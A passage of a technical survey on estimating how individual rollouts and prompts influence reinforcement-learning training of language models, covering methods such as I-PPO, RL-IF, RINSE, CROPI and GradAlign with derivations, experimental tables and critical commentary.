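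This target measures whether training on a rollout would make the reference solutions more likely, rather than measuring the return. For simplicity, this explanation assumes that every token in a rollout has the same advantage. A correct answer with a positive advantage passes the filter if its text resembles the reference solutions, meaning that their gradients align. PPO would make the text of a wrong answer with a negative advantage less likely, so the filter drops that answer if it resembles the reference solutions and keeps it otherwise.

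Shu and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Rho-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-4B and LLaMA-3-8B. The tasks were three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, CollegeMath and MATH), olympiad physics, and multiple-choice questions about everyday behavior. Each model wrote eight answers to every question. I-PPO improved on PPO on average across the 25 combinations of model and task.

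| Measure | Average gain over PPO |
|---|---|
| Share of all answers that are correct | 7.4 points |
| Questions on which the most common answer is correct | 3.5 points |
| Questions with at least one correct answer in eight | 2.1 points |

The share of correct answers rose most for LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K, from 55.7% to 68.3%. The measures differ because I-PPO mainly makes a model more consistent on questions it could already sometimes solve.

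The gains are consistent, but the reported errors seem to come from testing one trained model repeatedly, not from repeating the training. I-PPO also learns from reference solutions throughout training, whereas PPO's reward depends only on the final answer. A fairer baseline would be PPO with the supervised loss on the same solutions added. I-PPO did better than both dropping a random half of the rollouts and filtering without the weights.

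Scoring takes 0.12 seconds per rollout, or about a minute for a buffer of 512, so the early rounds are slower than PPO's. Later rounds get shorter as more rollouts have negative scores, and training stops when no rollout has a positive score.

### Does it remove unfaithful reasoning?

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a reward for the final answer reinforces that reasoning anyway. Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the mathematics rollouts with correct answers into four groups: sound reasoning, faulty logic, nonsense, and shortcuts that skip essential steps. Nonsense was rare. The table shows how common the other two flaws were among rollouts with negative and positive scores.

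| Model | Faulty logic, negative scores | Faulty logic, positive scores | Shortcuts, negative scores | Shortcuts, positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 9.1% | 3.6% | 30.4% | 18.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.5% | 1.8% | 28.1% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.7% | 0.6% | 25.7% | 13.1% |
| Phi-3-4B | 1.9% | 0.6% | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.1% | 0.8% | 27.3% | 11.4% |

Both flaws were roughly two to three times as common among the rollouts that I-PPO dropped, so the scores carry some information about reasoning quality. But 59–75% of the dropped rollouts had neither these flaws nor nonsense, so the filter removes more sound reasoning than bad.

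Most of the flaws are shortcuts, and many of these are simply brief reasoning. In one example, the rollout notes that there are 3 dogs for every 2 cats and that there are 14 cats, then concludes that there are 21 dogs. It is hard to call this unfaithful. A gradient from detailed solutions would favor longer working anyway, and many high-scored rollouts ended with a line in the required format. The figures for faulty logic are more relevant but less certain, because GPT-4o disagreed with human labels on 7 of 100 rollouts, and the rate of faulty logic was below 7% for four of the five models. The labels also describe the training rollouts, so they don't show whether the finished models reason better.

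*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score, the similarity between each correct rollout and an expert solution to the same problem, measured with a compact vector computed from the output layer's gradient. It adds this score to the reward in GRPO instead of using it to filter. On six problems that allow several methods, correct rollouts averaged 0.45 when they used the expert's method and 0.13 when they used a different one. A low score can therefore indicate an unusual solution as well as a bad one.

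Zheng and colleagues limit the damage by giving wrong answers no bonus and never reducing the reward of a correct one. Their method outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and added less than 9% to the training time. I-PPO discards the unusual correct solutions.

### What a local score leaves out

A local score measures only a sample's effect on optimization within one round. Liu and colleagues removed single samples from training in LunarLander and measured the effect after different numbers of rounds. Some samples that helped stabilize the lander looked harmful at first but proved helpful later. Local scores also tended to overrate samples from late in an episode.

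They then removed subsets of the data, retrained for two rounds with new rollouts, and compared the results with the summed TracIn scores. The rank correlation, known as the linear datamodeling score, was 0.14 on one simulated robot and 0.06 on another, where the uncertainty was larger than the value. Scores at this level can still be useful for filtering, which only requires them to be right on average over thousands of records, but explaining why one record mattered requires much greater accuracy.

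Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a score does not predict how training would have gone without the record. The scores also assume plain gradient descent, but the language-model experiments used Adam.

A local score can't identify a cause outside its own round. Nautiyal planted a behavior early in training, then used the local method to search a buffer from late in training for the rollouts responsible. The method found none of them because they weren't in the buffer. To trace a behavior that appears at the end of training, developers would have to save the data and parameters from every round in which it might have started.

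## How is a rollout's influence followed across later rounds?

The direct way to follow a sample's effect across rounds is to delete it and train again from that point, but doing this for every sample in a run takes far too much compute. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (2024) calculates the number of iterations needed for an agent that collects one experience per iteration. Testing each of $I$ experiences takes another $I$ iterations, so the total grows as $I^2$. Liu and colleagues developed RL-IF to estimate the effects from the records of a single run.

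### What the score estimates

Liu and colleagues delete one use of a sample $z$ in one minibatch and let the altered policy generate its own rollouts in every later round. If $\theta_{\text{end}}$ and $\theta_{\text{end}}^{-z}$ are the final parameters with and without that use, the leave-one-out effect is

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z;f)=f(\theta_{\text{end}})-f(\theta_{\text{end}}^{-z}).$$

For the target $f$, Liu and colleagues use the surrogate for return that Hu and colleagues use within one round, but their reference policy is the policy at the end of the period they study. They estimate the advantages on that policy's own rollouts. They prove that, with this reference policy and exact advantages, RL-LOO equals the change in the final expected return, apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the parameter change.

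### Carrying a perturbation forward

RL-IF replaces the second training run with a derivative. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the deletion displaces the parameters, to first order. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which an update on a minibatch of $b$ samples moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x\nabla\ell(\theta,x)$, where $\ell$ is the PPO loss. Without $z$, one term of this sum is missing, so right after the update

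$$\Delta=\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta,z).$$

The next update starts from $\theta+\Delta$ instead of $\theta$. Its gradient differs by $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the average Hessian over the minibatch, and the step subtracts $\eta$ times this difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=A\Delta,\qquad A=\mathrm{Id}-\eta H.$$

In the optimization effect, later training partly undoes the parameter displacement from a rollout in directions where the loss curves upwards and amplifies it where the loss curves downwards.

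From the next round on, the data change as well. A random draw has no gradient, but its probability does. If the deletion displaces the policy at the start of a round by $\Delta_{\text{start}}$, the probability of a recorded rollout $x$ changes by the fraction $\nabla\log P(x)\cdot\Delta_{\text{start}}$. A rollout that would have been 2% more likely should get 2% more weight in the update. Adding up these changes in weight over the minibatch gives

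$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=A\Delta+B\,\Delta_{\text{start}},\qquad B=-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\,\nabla\log P(x)^\top.$$

The second term is the sampling effect. It depends on $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ because the policy generates all of a round's data before the round's first update. After the last update, the influence score is

$$I(z;f)=-\nabla f(\theta_{\text{end}})\cdot\Delta_{\text{end}},$$

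with a minus sign because $\Delta$ describes a deletion.

TracIn leaves out both effects, so in the example with three rated responses it missed the 0.003 that response B added to the credit for citing a source. The recursion recovers this amount exactly. Deleting the step on B displaces the two parameters by $(0,\,0.03)$, and the next step on C changes this displacement to $(-0.003,\,0.027)$.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara introduced the optimization half of the recursion for supervised learning in 2019. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that its first-order error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining updates. On a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of actual retraining fell from 0.79 to 0.21 when the learning rate rose a hundredfold, even with the formula matched to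 the optimizer.

### A one-parameter example

Suppose the model has one parameter and gets one update per round, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. Then $A=1-0.1=0.9$, so 90% of the displacement remains after each round. If the sampling term is $B=0.02$, the factor becomes $0.9+0.02=0.92$, because $\Delta$ and $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ are the same when there is only one update per round.

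| Later rounds | Left with optimization effect only | Left with both effects | Share due to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 67% |

A sampling effect that is hard to notice after one round can make up most of a rollout's influence after fifty, although little of that influence remains by then.

The recursion can be checked against exact effects in the earlier model that answers one question in each of two rounds. In that model, the first answer raised the final parameter by 0.424 under replay and by 0.485 when the model answered afresh. The recursion gives 0.427 without the sampling term and 0.471 with it, averaged over the possible second answers. A real calculation has only one recorded second answer. The sampling term adds 0.071 if that answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, because a wrong answer has no gradient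 to reweight in this example. Estimates of the sampling effect are therefore noisy even when they are correct on average.

### One pass backwards

Carrying a separate $\Delta$ forward for every sample would take one pass through the rest of training per sample, so Liu and colleagues run the calculation backwards. They start with $U=\nabla f(\theta_{\text{end}})$ and replace $U$ with $AU=U-\eta HU$ at each update on the way back. At any point, $U$ indicates which parameter displacements there would raise the final target. Each sample in that update's minibatch gets the score $-\frac{\eta}{b}\,U\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta,z)$, so a single pass scores every sample in every round. To include the sampling effect, they sum $B^\top U$ over each round's updates and add the total to $U$ when the pass reaches the start of the round.

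The Hessian would be far too large to store, but the pass needs only its product with $U$:

$$HU=\nabla_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta\bar\ell(\theta)\cdot U\big),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over the minibatch and $U$ stays fixed. Differentiating this single number takes a small multiple of the time for an ordinary gradient. The product $B^\top U$ is cheaper still. For each sample, the dot product of $U$ with the loss gradient gives one number, which multiplies $\nabla\log P(x)$.

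The pass also needs the parameters before every update and a record of which samples each minibatch contained. Liu and colleagues trained only a LoRA correction to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which keeps these records small. They also replaced $H$ with an average of matrices $gg^\top$, where $g$ is one sample's gradient, so that $HU$ reduces to dot products too.

### Harmful at first, helpful later

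The recursion shows how a sample can look harmful at first and prove helpful later, as some did in LunarLander. In the example with rated responses, suppose a sample pushes the two parameters by $(-0.001,\,-0.03)$. At first it lowers the credit for citing a source, so a local filter would discard it. One later step on C turns the push into $(0.0021,\,-0.0269)$, which raises that credit.

Liu and colleagues also gave RL-IF the two-round test in which TracIn scored low on two simulated robots. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples and retrained 32 times without each subset. The table gives the linear datamodeling scores with standard errors.

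| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on both robots, but all the correlations are low. A rank correlation of 0.22 explains less than 5% of the variance in the ranks. Some of the shortfall must come from noise in the retraining, which even 32 repetitions may not remove. RL-IF's lead of 0.14 over TracIn on Ant is also uncertain, since TracIn's standard error alone is 0.10.

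### How large is the sampling effect?

The two versions of RL-IF scored almost identically on both robots. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization effect usually dominates, and they use the simpler version in practice. However, the test covers only two consecutive rounds, so a displacement passes from one round to the next at most once. In the corresponding row of the one-parameter example, sampling accounts for 2% of the effect.

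The sampling term they compute is also incomplete. It should use the probability of the whole record, including the state, but it uses only the probability of the action in that state, so it omits the effect of an altered policy reaching different states. For a walking robot, the omitted effect could be the larger part, because a different stride changes every position that follows. The problem disappears for a language model if the unit is a whole response and the prompts are fixed, because only the response's log-probability then depends on the policy.

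The ratio $\rho$ in PPO's loss divides by the probability under the policy that generated the data, so the average gradient does not depend on which policy that was. The Hessian of this loss therefore already includes the effect of changed action probabilities. For the model that answers correctly with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$, with advantage 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which does not change to first order at $p=0.5$. With the plain loss $-\log\pi$ for a correct answer, the optimization effect contributes −0.125 and the sampling effect +0.125, so they cancel as they should. With $\rho$ in the loss, the optimization effect alone gives the correct value of 0, and adding 0.125 counts the same change twice. If this analysis is right, comparing the two versions reveals little about the size of the true sampling effect.

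In FrozenLake, the small grid game, the sampling term did seem to help. Liu and colleagues compared each sample's score with the effect of deleting it, again over two rounds with new rollouts. The correlation was 0.69 when the score included both the sampling and optimization effects, 0.46 with the optimization effect alone and 0.54 for TracIn. The standard errors of the last two are about 0.16, so the ranking could be partly due to chance.

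Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between FrozenLake and the robot tasks to curvature and learning rate. The largest curvature they measured was 1.3 in FrozenLake, 65 in HalfCheetah and 2,400 in Ant, and FrozenLake's learning rate was 50 times as high. They did not report these measurements for language models. For a language model, the gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the sampling effect may matter more for long reasoning than for the 30-token continuations in their experiment.

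### What the theorem covers

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the sampling effect. Let $A_t$ be the combined optimization matrix for all the updates in round $t$, and $C_t$ the same matrix with the sampling terms included. Over $N$ later rounds,

$$\Big\|\prod_t C_t-\prod_t A_t\Big\|\le\big(e^{\alpha}N^{\alpha}-1\big)\prod_t\|A_t\|,\qquad \alpha=\frac{G\sqrt{L}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}.$$

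$G$ bounds the size of the loss gradients, $L$ bounds the average squared size of $\nabla\log P$, and $\Lambda$ bounds the curvature. $\eta_0$ is the learning rate in the first later round multiplied by the number of updates per round. If $\alpha$ is small, the bracket is about $\alpha(1+\log N)$, which grows very slowly with $N$. Over 50 rounds, the bracket is 5% with $\alpha=0.01$, but about 135 with $\alpha=1$, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

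The slow growth depends on a learning rate that falls to a half in the second round after the sample's, a third in the third, and so on. One training run cannot follow this schedule for samples from different rounds, and Liu and colleagues list a single learning rate for each task. In the one-parameter example, sampling would make the displacement after 50 rounds about 10% larger under the shrinking schedule, but three times as large under the constant learning rate.

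The theorem also requires $\eta_0\Lambda<1$. Training on Ant made 20 passes through the data in each round, so it made at least 20 updates, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate and the measured curvature of 2,400 gives at least 4.8. The comparison is rough because that run used Adam, but it suggests that the guarantee does not apply to Ant, one of the two robots on which the versions agreed.

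### Holding the recorded data fixed

*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier ICLR 2026 workshop paper by four of the same researchers, defined influence without any sampling effect. It introduced replay-based leave-one-out (replay-LOO), which keeps the recorded later rollouts. The first-order estimate of replay-LOO is the recursion with $B=0$, the same calculation as RL-IF's optimization-only version. RL-IF therefore changed the definition of the true effect more than it changed the score that people would compute.

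Liu and colleagues found that, under replay, RL-IF's scores correlated strongly with the effects of actual deletions, and the correlation declined slowly as the horizon grew from one round to five. TracIn did well at one round but failed over longer horizons.

But an accurate estimate under replay can have the wrong sign for real training. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves this with a learner that chooses between two options in each of two rounds. After a reward, the learner raises the probability of the option it chose, and it takes a larger step if that option was unlikely. In the first round it chooses option 1 and receives a reward, so the probability of option 1 rises from 25% to 50%. In the second round both options nearly always give a reward, and the learner takes a large step.

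With the second choice held fixed, the first reward slightly lowers the final probability of option 1. If the learner chose option 1 again, its higher probability made the second step smaller, by enough to outweigh the head start. If it chose option 2, the step away from option 1 was larger. When the learner can choose afresh, the first reward also makes option 1 more likely to be chosen and reinforced. Suppose the second step size is 1.5, option 1 always pays and option 2 pays 95% of the time. Rege's formulas then give the first update an influence of −0.017 under replay and +0.225 with a new choice. (The explanation in Rege's main text involves a reward of zero, which would cause no update under the paper's own rule.)

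Rege also proves that replay cannot reveal the true effect in general, because even the results of replaying every possible record don't determine how the deletion changes which record occurs. The exception is a learner that affects later data only through known action probabilities. One can then reweight the recorded data by how much more or less likely the altered policy was to produce them than the original policy, and RL-IF's sampling term is a first-order version of this. Training a language model on fixed prompts with a fixed checker is one such case.

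Replay is more accurate when the learning rate is small. In Rege's two-option setting, if the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the gap between replay and the true effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The effect itself typically shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, so the gap also shrinks relative to the effect. However, Rege's bound on the gap grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so small steps don't guarantee accurate replay over a long run.

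### Filtering with RINSE

Liu and colleagues use the scores in a filtering method called RINSE. It works through training in windows of up to five rounds:

1. Ordinary PPO trains for up to five rounds and saves all the data and parameters. The window ends early if the average return falls.
2. The backward pass scores every sample in the window by its effect on the window's final policy, using the optimization effect only.
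3. RINSE drops the samples with the most negative scores, usually 10% of the data.
4. Training goes back to the start of the window and repeats on the remaining recorded data. The resulting policy starts the next window.

The repeated training generates no new rollouts, so replay-LOO is the right quantity for it. RINSE's success is therefore no evidence that the sampling effect is small.

The table compares RINSE with Hu and colleagues' iterative influence-based filtering (IIF). It shows the rollouts and time each method needed to match standard PPO's performance, averaged over three target levels, with standard PPO at 100%.

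| Task | Rollouts, IIF | Rollouts, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 110% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 58% | 45% | 75% | 64% |
| LunarLander | 53% | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 75% | 47% | 95% | 68% |
| Hopper | 72% | 64% | 95% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 133% | 116% |

Liu and colleagues report that RINSE saved 42.8% of rollouts on average, although the figures in this table imply about 44%. IIF saved 32%. They dropped the share of data that worked best for IIF, so the comparison is fair to IIF in that respect. RINSE saved only 12% of the time on average, because scoring and repeated training added 62–128% to the time for each round. It is better suited to tasks where rollouts are hard to collect, such as work with physical robots, than to tasks that can be simulated quickly.

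Some of the gain may come from the stopping rule and repeated training rather than the scores. When the return falls, RINSE goes back and repeats the updates that led to the fall. When Liu and colleagues used fixed-length windows without the stopping rule, progress on Ant and BipedalWalker became slow and erratic. A useful control would keep the stopping rule and repeated training but drop random samples. Liu and colleagues also found that windows longer than about five rounds didn't help further and sometimes did slight harm, so RINSE follows influence over a few rounds rather than a whole run.

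Training GPT-Neo 2.7B to be less toxic ran for 300 rounds, each with 64 rollouts and 32 updates, and each window covered only two rounds. A round of RINSE took about 1.5 times as long as a round of standard training, but RINSE needed far fewer rounds, so it was more than three times as fast overall. It was also more than twice as fast as IIF. At equal toxicity, its text was no less fluent and slightly more varied, so the model had not lowered toxicity just by writing gibberish.

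Like Hu and colleagues' result, the speed-up on test toxicity is weakened by the use of a Danish classifier on English text. The training reward, which came from a different classifier, also rose faster with RINSE. The comparison may understate how well IIF can perform, because both methods used a discard setting of 10%, whereas Hu and colleagues had IIF drop about half of the rollouts in their own toxicity experiment.

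## How is the influence of a prompt estimated?

A rollout exists only within one training run, so knowing that it did harm doesn't help anyone build a better dataset. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or judge model checks each final answer, and developers clean and release datasets of prompts with reference answers. A curator has to decide whether to keep or drop each prompt, so they want to know how much training on it would improve the model's answers to other prompts.

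### The gradient of a prompt

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the current model solves prompt $x$. With a reward $R$ of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, $p(x)$ is also the expected reward, and its gradient is

$$\nabla p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

To first order, a training step on $x$ changes the success rate on a validation prompt $x'$ in proportion to $\nabla p(x)\cdot\nabla p(x')$. This is the usual gradient dot product, except that each gradient is an average over responses the model must first generate. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* reports that, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a batch of 128 prompts, generating the responses took 320 seconds, while the forward and backward passes took 36. Each update to the model also makes the estimates a little more out of date.

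The size of the gradient depends on how often the model succeeds. Let $h_+$ and $h_-$ be the averages of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over correct and wrong responses. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average over all responses is zero, or $p\,h_++(1-p)\,h_-=0$. It follows that

$$\nabla p=p\,h_+=p(1-p)\,(h_+-h_-).$$

If the model always solves the prompt or always fails it, every response gets the same reward and the gradient is zero. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the gradient's factor of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of solving the prompt, to about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in large groups. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that this division leaves the expected direction of the gradient unchanged when rewards are right-or-wrong, but gives a counterexample for graded rewards.

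In practice, many prompts give no gradient well before the model's success rate on them reaches 0% or 100%. A group of eight rollouts contains both right and wrong answers 99% of the time if the model solves the prompt half the time, 57% of the time at a success rate of 90%, and 8% of the time at 99%. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models (2023)* found that, as expected, performance in real training improved less on prompts whose rewards varied little at the start. Under supervised fine-tuning, the improvement was more even across prompts.

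A prompt's influence score therefore applies only to the checkpoint at which it was computed. Even if a prompt scores zero at one checkpoint, removing it from the whole run could have an effect. For example, the model may fail a hard problem in every attempt until it has learned the method from easier ones, and the hard problem may then become one of the most useful.

### Agreement with the average training gradient

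*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu et al., 2025) defines the influence of a training example as how much the final training reward would change if the example were removed. Its estimator, RFT-Inf, avoids retraining by working backward through the training run and approximating the change between neighboring steps.

The approximation is easiest to see with $N$ prompts and one update per step on all of them. Let $g_x$ be the gradient of prompt $x$ and $\bar g$ the average over the training set. Each step moves the parameters by $\eta_t\bar g$, of which prompt $x$ contributes $\frac{\eta_t}{N}g_x$. Leaving out that contribution lowers the average training reward by about $\frac{\eta_t}{N}\,\bar g\cdot g_x$. Adding up the steps gives

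$$I(x)\approx\frac1N\sum_t\eta_t\;\bar g(\theta_t)\cdot g_x(\theta_t).$$

Tan, Wu and colleagues had derived the same form for image classifiers in *Data Pruning via Moving-one-Sample-out* (2023), using losses and averaging over the other $N-1$ examples. The formula amounts to TracIn with average training performance as the target. Although the definition refers to the end of training, the formula omits the effect of a missing contribution on later updates and rollouts.

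The 2023 work also gives an error bound, but it is too loose to be useful. If no gradient is longer than $g$ and the learning rate $\eta$ is constant, the score can't exceed $\frac{T}{N}\eta g^2$ after $T$ steps. The error bound contains a term of order $T\eta g^2$, which is $N$ times that limit.

RFT-Inf needs no validation set, but like Hu and colleagues' filter, it favors agreement with the majority and can't correct errors that many examples share. A prompt that teaches a rare skill may also score near zero because few other prompts use that skill. Tan and colleagues report that RFT-Inf raised the reward and sped up convergence.

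A successor called DIEM, from Tan, Wu and colleagues' *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (2026), applies the idea inside each training step. It scores each example by the dot product of its gradient with the batch's total gradient, then reweights the batch. The researchers trained four Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on about 15,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 1.7 to 3.4 points higher with DIEM than with GRPO, and higher than with two methods that select data before training. On larger vision-language models, one run took 71.2 hours with DIEM, compared with 70.3 without it.

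It is hard to see why DIEM's reweighting should help. DIEM chooses the weights that maximize the weighted sum of the scores while keeping the length of the total update fixed. That sum is proportional to the dot product of the new update with the original one, which is largest when both point in the same direction. The best weights are therefore all equal, which is ordinary GRPO. If the experiments used the scores and the optimization as published, the gains must come from something else, such as approximations in the code or differences between training runs.

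### Gradients from old rollouts

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* presents CROPI, a method that estimates a prompt's influence on a chosen validation set without new rollouts. Before training, the original model $\beta$ generates several responses to every prompt. CROPI then uses these responses to estimate the gradients of later versions of the model.

One could correct exactly for the use of old responses by weighting each response by how much more likely the current model is to write it. That weight is a product over tokens:

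$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\beta(y\mid x)}=\prod_t\rho_t,\qquad\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\beta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the ratio were 1.01 at every token, the weight of a 1,000-token response would be about 21,000, and if it were 0.99, the weight would be about 0.00004, so a handful of responses would dominate the estimate.

CROPI uses a gentler correction that goes back to trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO. It starts from an exact identity. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the text before token $t$, and $A^\beta$ the advantage under the original model. Then

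$$J(\pi_\theta)=J(\beta)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_tA^\beta(s_t,y_t)\Big].$$

The expectation is over text from the current model. CROPI takes the contexts $s_t$ from the original model instead and corrects only the choice of the next token, by multiplying each term by $\rho_t$. Differentiating with $\nabla\rho_t=\rho_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and averaging over $K$ stored responses and their tokens, gives

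$$\hat g(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_t\rho_{k,t}\,\hat A_k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t}).$$

This is GRPO's gradient without clipping, and with the original model in place of the previous round's model.

The estimate is biased because the contexts come from old responses. Suppose the original model solved a type of problem with method A 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and training has reversed the proportions. The ratio corrects the weight of the token that determines the method. But the tokens that carry out method B come from only 10% of the stored responses, so they get a ninth of the weight they should, while those that carry out method A get nine times the weight they should.

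The CROPI paper argues that the bias is tolerable because the estimated KL divergence of the current model from the original, a measure of how much they differ, usually stays below 0.1. But GRPO computes this divergence per token, and even 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens. A typical response from the current model would then be about 22,000 times less likely under the original model.

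The advantages are old as well. If every stored response to a prompt was wrong, the prompt's estimated gradient stays at zero for the whole run, even after the model learns to solve it half the time and the true gradient is large. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, dropping prompts whose responses all had the same result left about 19,000 of the 47,000, so CROPI could never select the other 60%.

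CROPI's developers checked its estimator after 200 training steps on 50 problems that had mixed results under both the original and the current model. For 40 of the 50, the gradients from old and fresh rollouts had a cosine similarity above 0.6. But when they listed the 10% of gradients most similar to each gradient, the lists from old and fresh rollouts shared only 28.8% of their entries. Some of this disagreement may come from noise in the fresh gradients, which used only eight rollouts each. However, the check left out the prompts for which the estimate is wrongly zero, and the bias should grow after step 200.

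### Compressing, ranking and training in stages

CROPI trains all the parameters, so each gradient has billions of entries. It keeps a random subset of the entries, the same for every prompt, and multiplies them by a random matrix to get a short vector. Keeping a tenth of the entries preserved nearly 80% of the top-10% similarity lists, whereas projecting the full gradient preserved just 13%, hardly more than chance. Discarding entries can only lose information in theory, but the developers suspect that rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic made the full projection less accurate. For the training runs, they kept only 1% of the entries.

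A prompt's score is the cosine similarity between its compressed gradient and the summed gradient of the validation set. The cosine removes differences in gradient magnitude due to response length and success rate, so the score does not estimate the size of a prompt's effect. A prompt that the model solves 95% of the time can score as high as one it solves half the time.

When there are several validation sets, CROPI scores a prompt by adding up the reciprocals of its ranks on each set. A prompt ranked first on one set and 1,000th on another gets 1.001, while a prompt ranked third on both gets 0.667, so the score favors prompts that rank at the top on one set over prompts that rank fairly high on all of them. GRPO trains the model on the top tenth of the prompts for 100 or 200 steps, and then CROPI scores the whole pool again.

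The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH. Its validation problems came from these two benchmarks and are excluded from the reported results. The model scored 64.2% before training. The pass-rate, learnability and single-scoring methods each chose a tenth of the data once, at the start.

| Training data | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 68.0% | 69.4% |
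| Pass rate within a set range | 68.4% | 69.3% |
| Highest learnability, $p(1-p)$ | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Highest influence, scored once | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| Random tenth, redrawn at each stage | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| CROPI, rescored at each stage | 69.5% | 70.3% |

Training on all the data took 2.66 times as many steps as CROPI to reach a given accuracy. Scoring adds 1.2 hours to the 5.2 hours of training in each stage, which reduces the speed-up to 2.16 times, not counting the initial rollouts. If there were eight rollouts per prompt, as in training, generating them took as much compute as generating the rollouts for about 370 training steps, though they can be reused in other runs.

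CROPI's final gains are small. With up to 2,000 steps, accuracy peaked at 71.1% for CROPI and 70.2% for standard GRPO. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CROPI led by 1.2 points on four targeted benchmarks after 600 steps, but most of that lead came from the AIME 2024 competition, which had only 24 problems left after removing those used for validation. On average, the model solved 4.2 of them with CROPI and 3.2 with standard training.

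Selecting prompts by influence scores computed only once did slightly worse than the two simple rules by step 1,000, so the advantage appears only when the scores are recomputed. The stages with randomly chosen prompts show that changing the data is not enough by itself. The comparison lacks a pass-rate rule that also updates at every stage.

### Pass rates and hidden states

Yang and colleagues make that comparison in their experiments with GradAlign, which uses fresh rollouts instead of old ones. In each round, GradAlign generates 16 responses to each of 5,120 candidate prompts, ranks the prompts by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the validation gradient, and trains on the top quarter. This increases computation by about 65%. A competing rule, also updated every round, picks the prompts with success rates closest to 50%.

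In one test, Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on mathematics problems after the rewards for half of the prompts were replaced with coin flips. A coin-flip prompt always has a success rate near 50%, which is ideal under the rival rule, but its expected gradient is zero because the reward doesn't depend on the response. The table also includes a method that compares gradients within the training set and uses no validation problems.

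| Selection | Coin-flip prompts at step 0 | Coin-flip prompts at step 100 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4% |
| Similarity within the training set | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 37.2% |
| Success rate closest to 50% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2% |

The success-rate rule fails here because $p(1-p)$ measures how much a prompt can change the model but not the direction of the change. Similarity within the training set identified many coin-flip prompts at first but almost none by step 100, which is a reason to be cautious about RFT-Inf's reliance on the average training gradient.

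This test puts the success-rate rule at an unusually large disadvantage. On ordinary web data the differences were much smaller, with average test accuracies of 47.1% for GradAlign, 45.0% for random selection and 44.3% for the success-rate rule. Gradients helped more when the validation set represented an uncommon task. Number puzzles made up 12% of one training pool and 93% of GradAlign's first selection, and accuracy on them reached 34.0%, compared with 10.4% for random selection. With only ten validation problems, GradAlign still reached 32.7%. *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses only eight validation prompts to filter individual rollouts.

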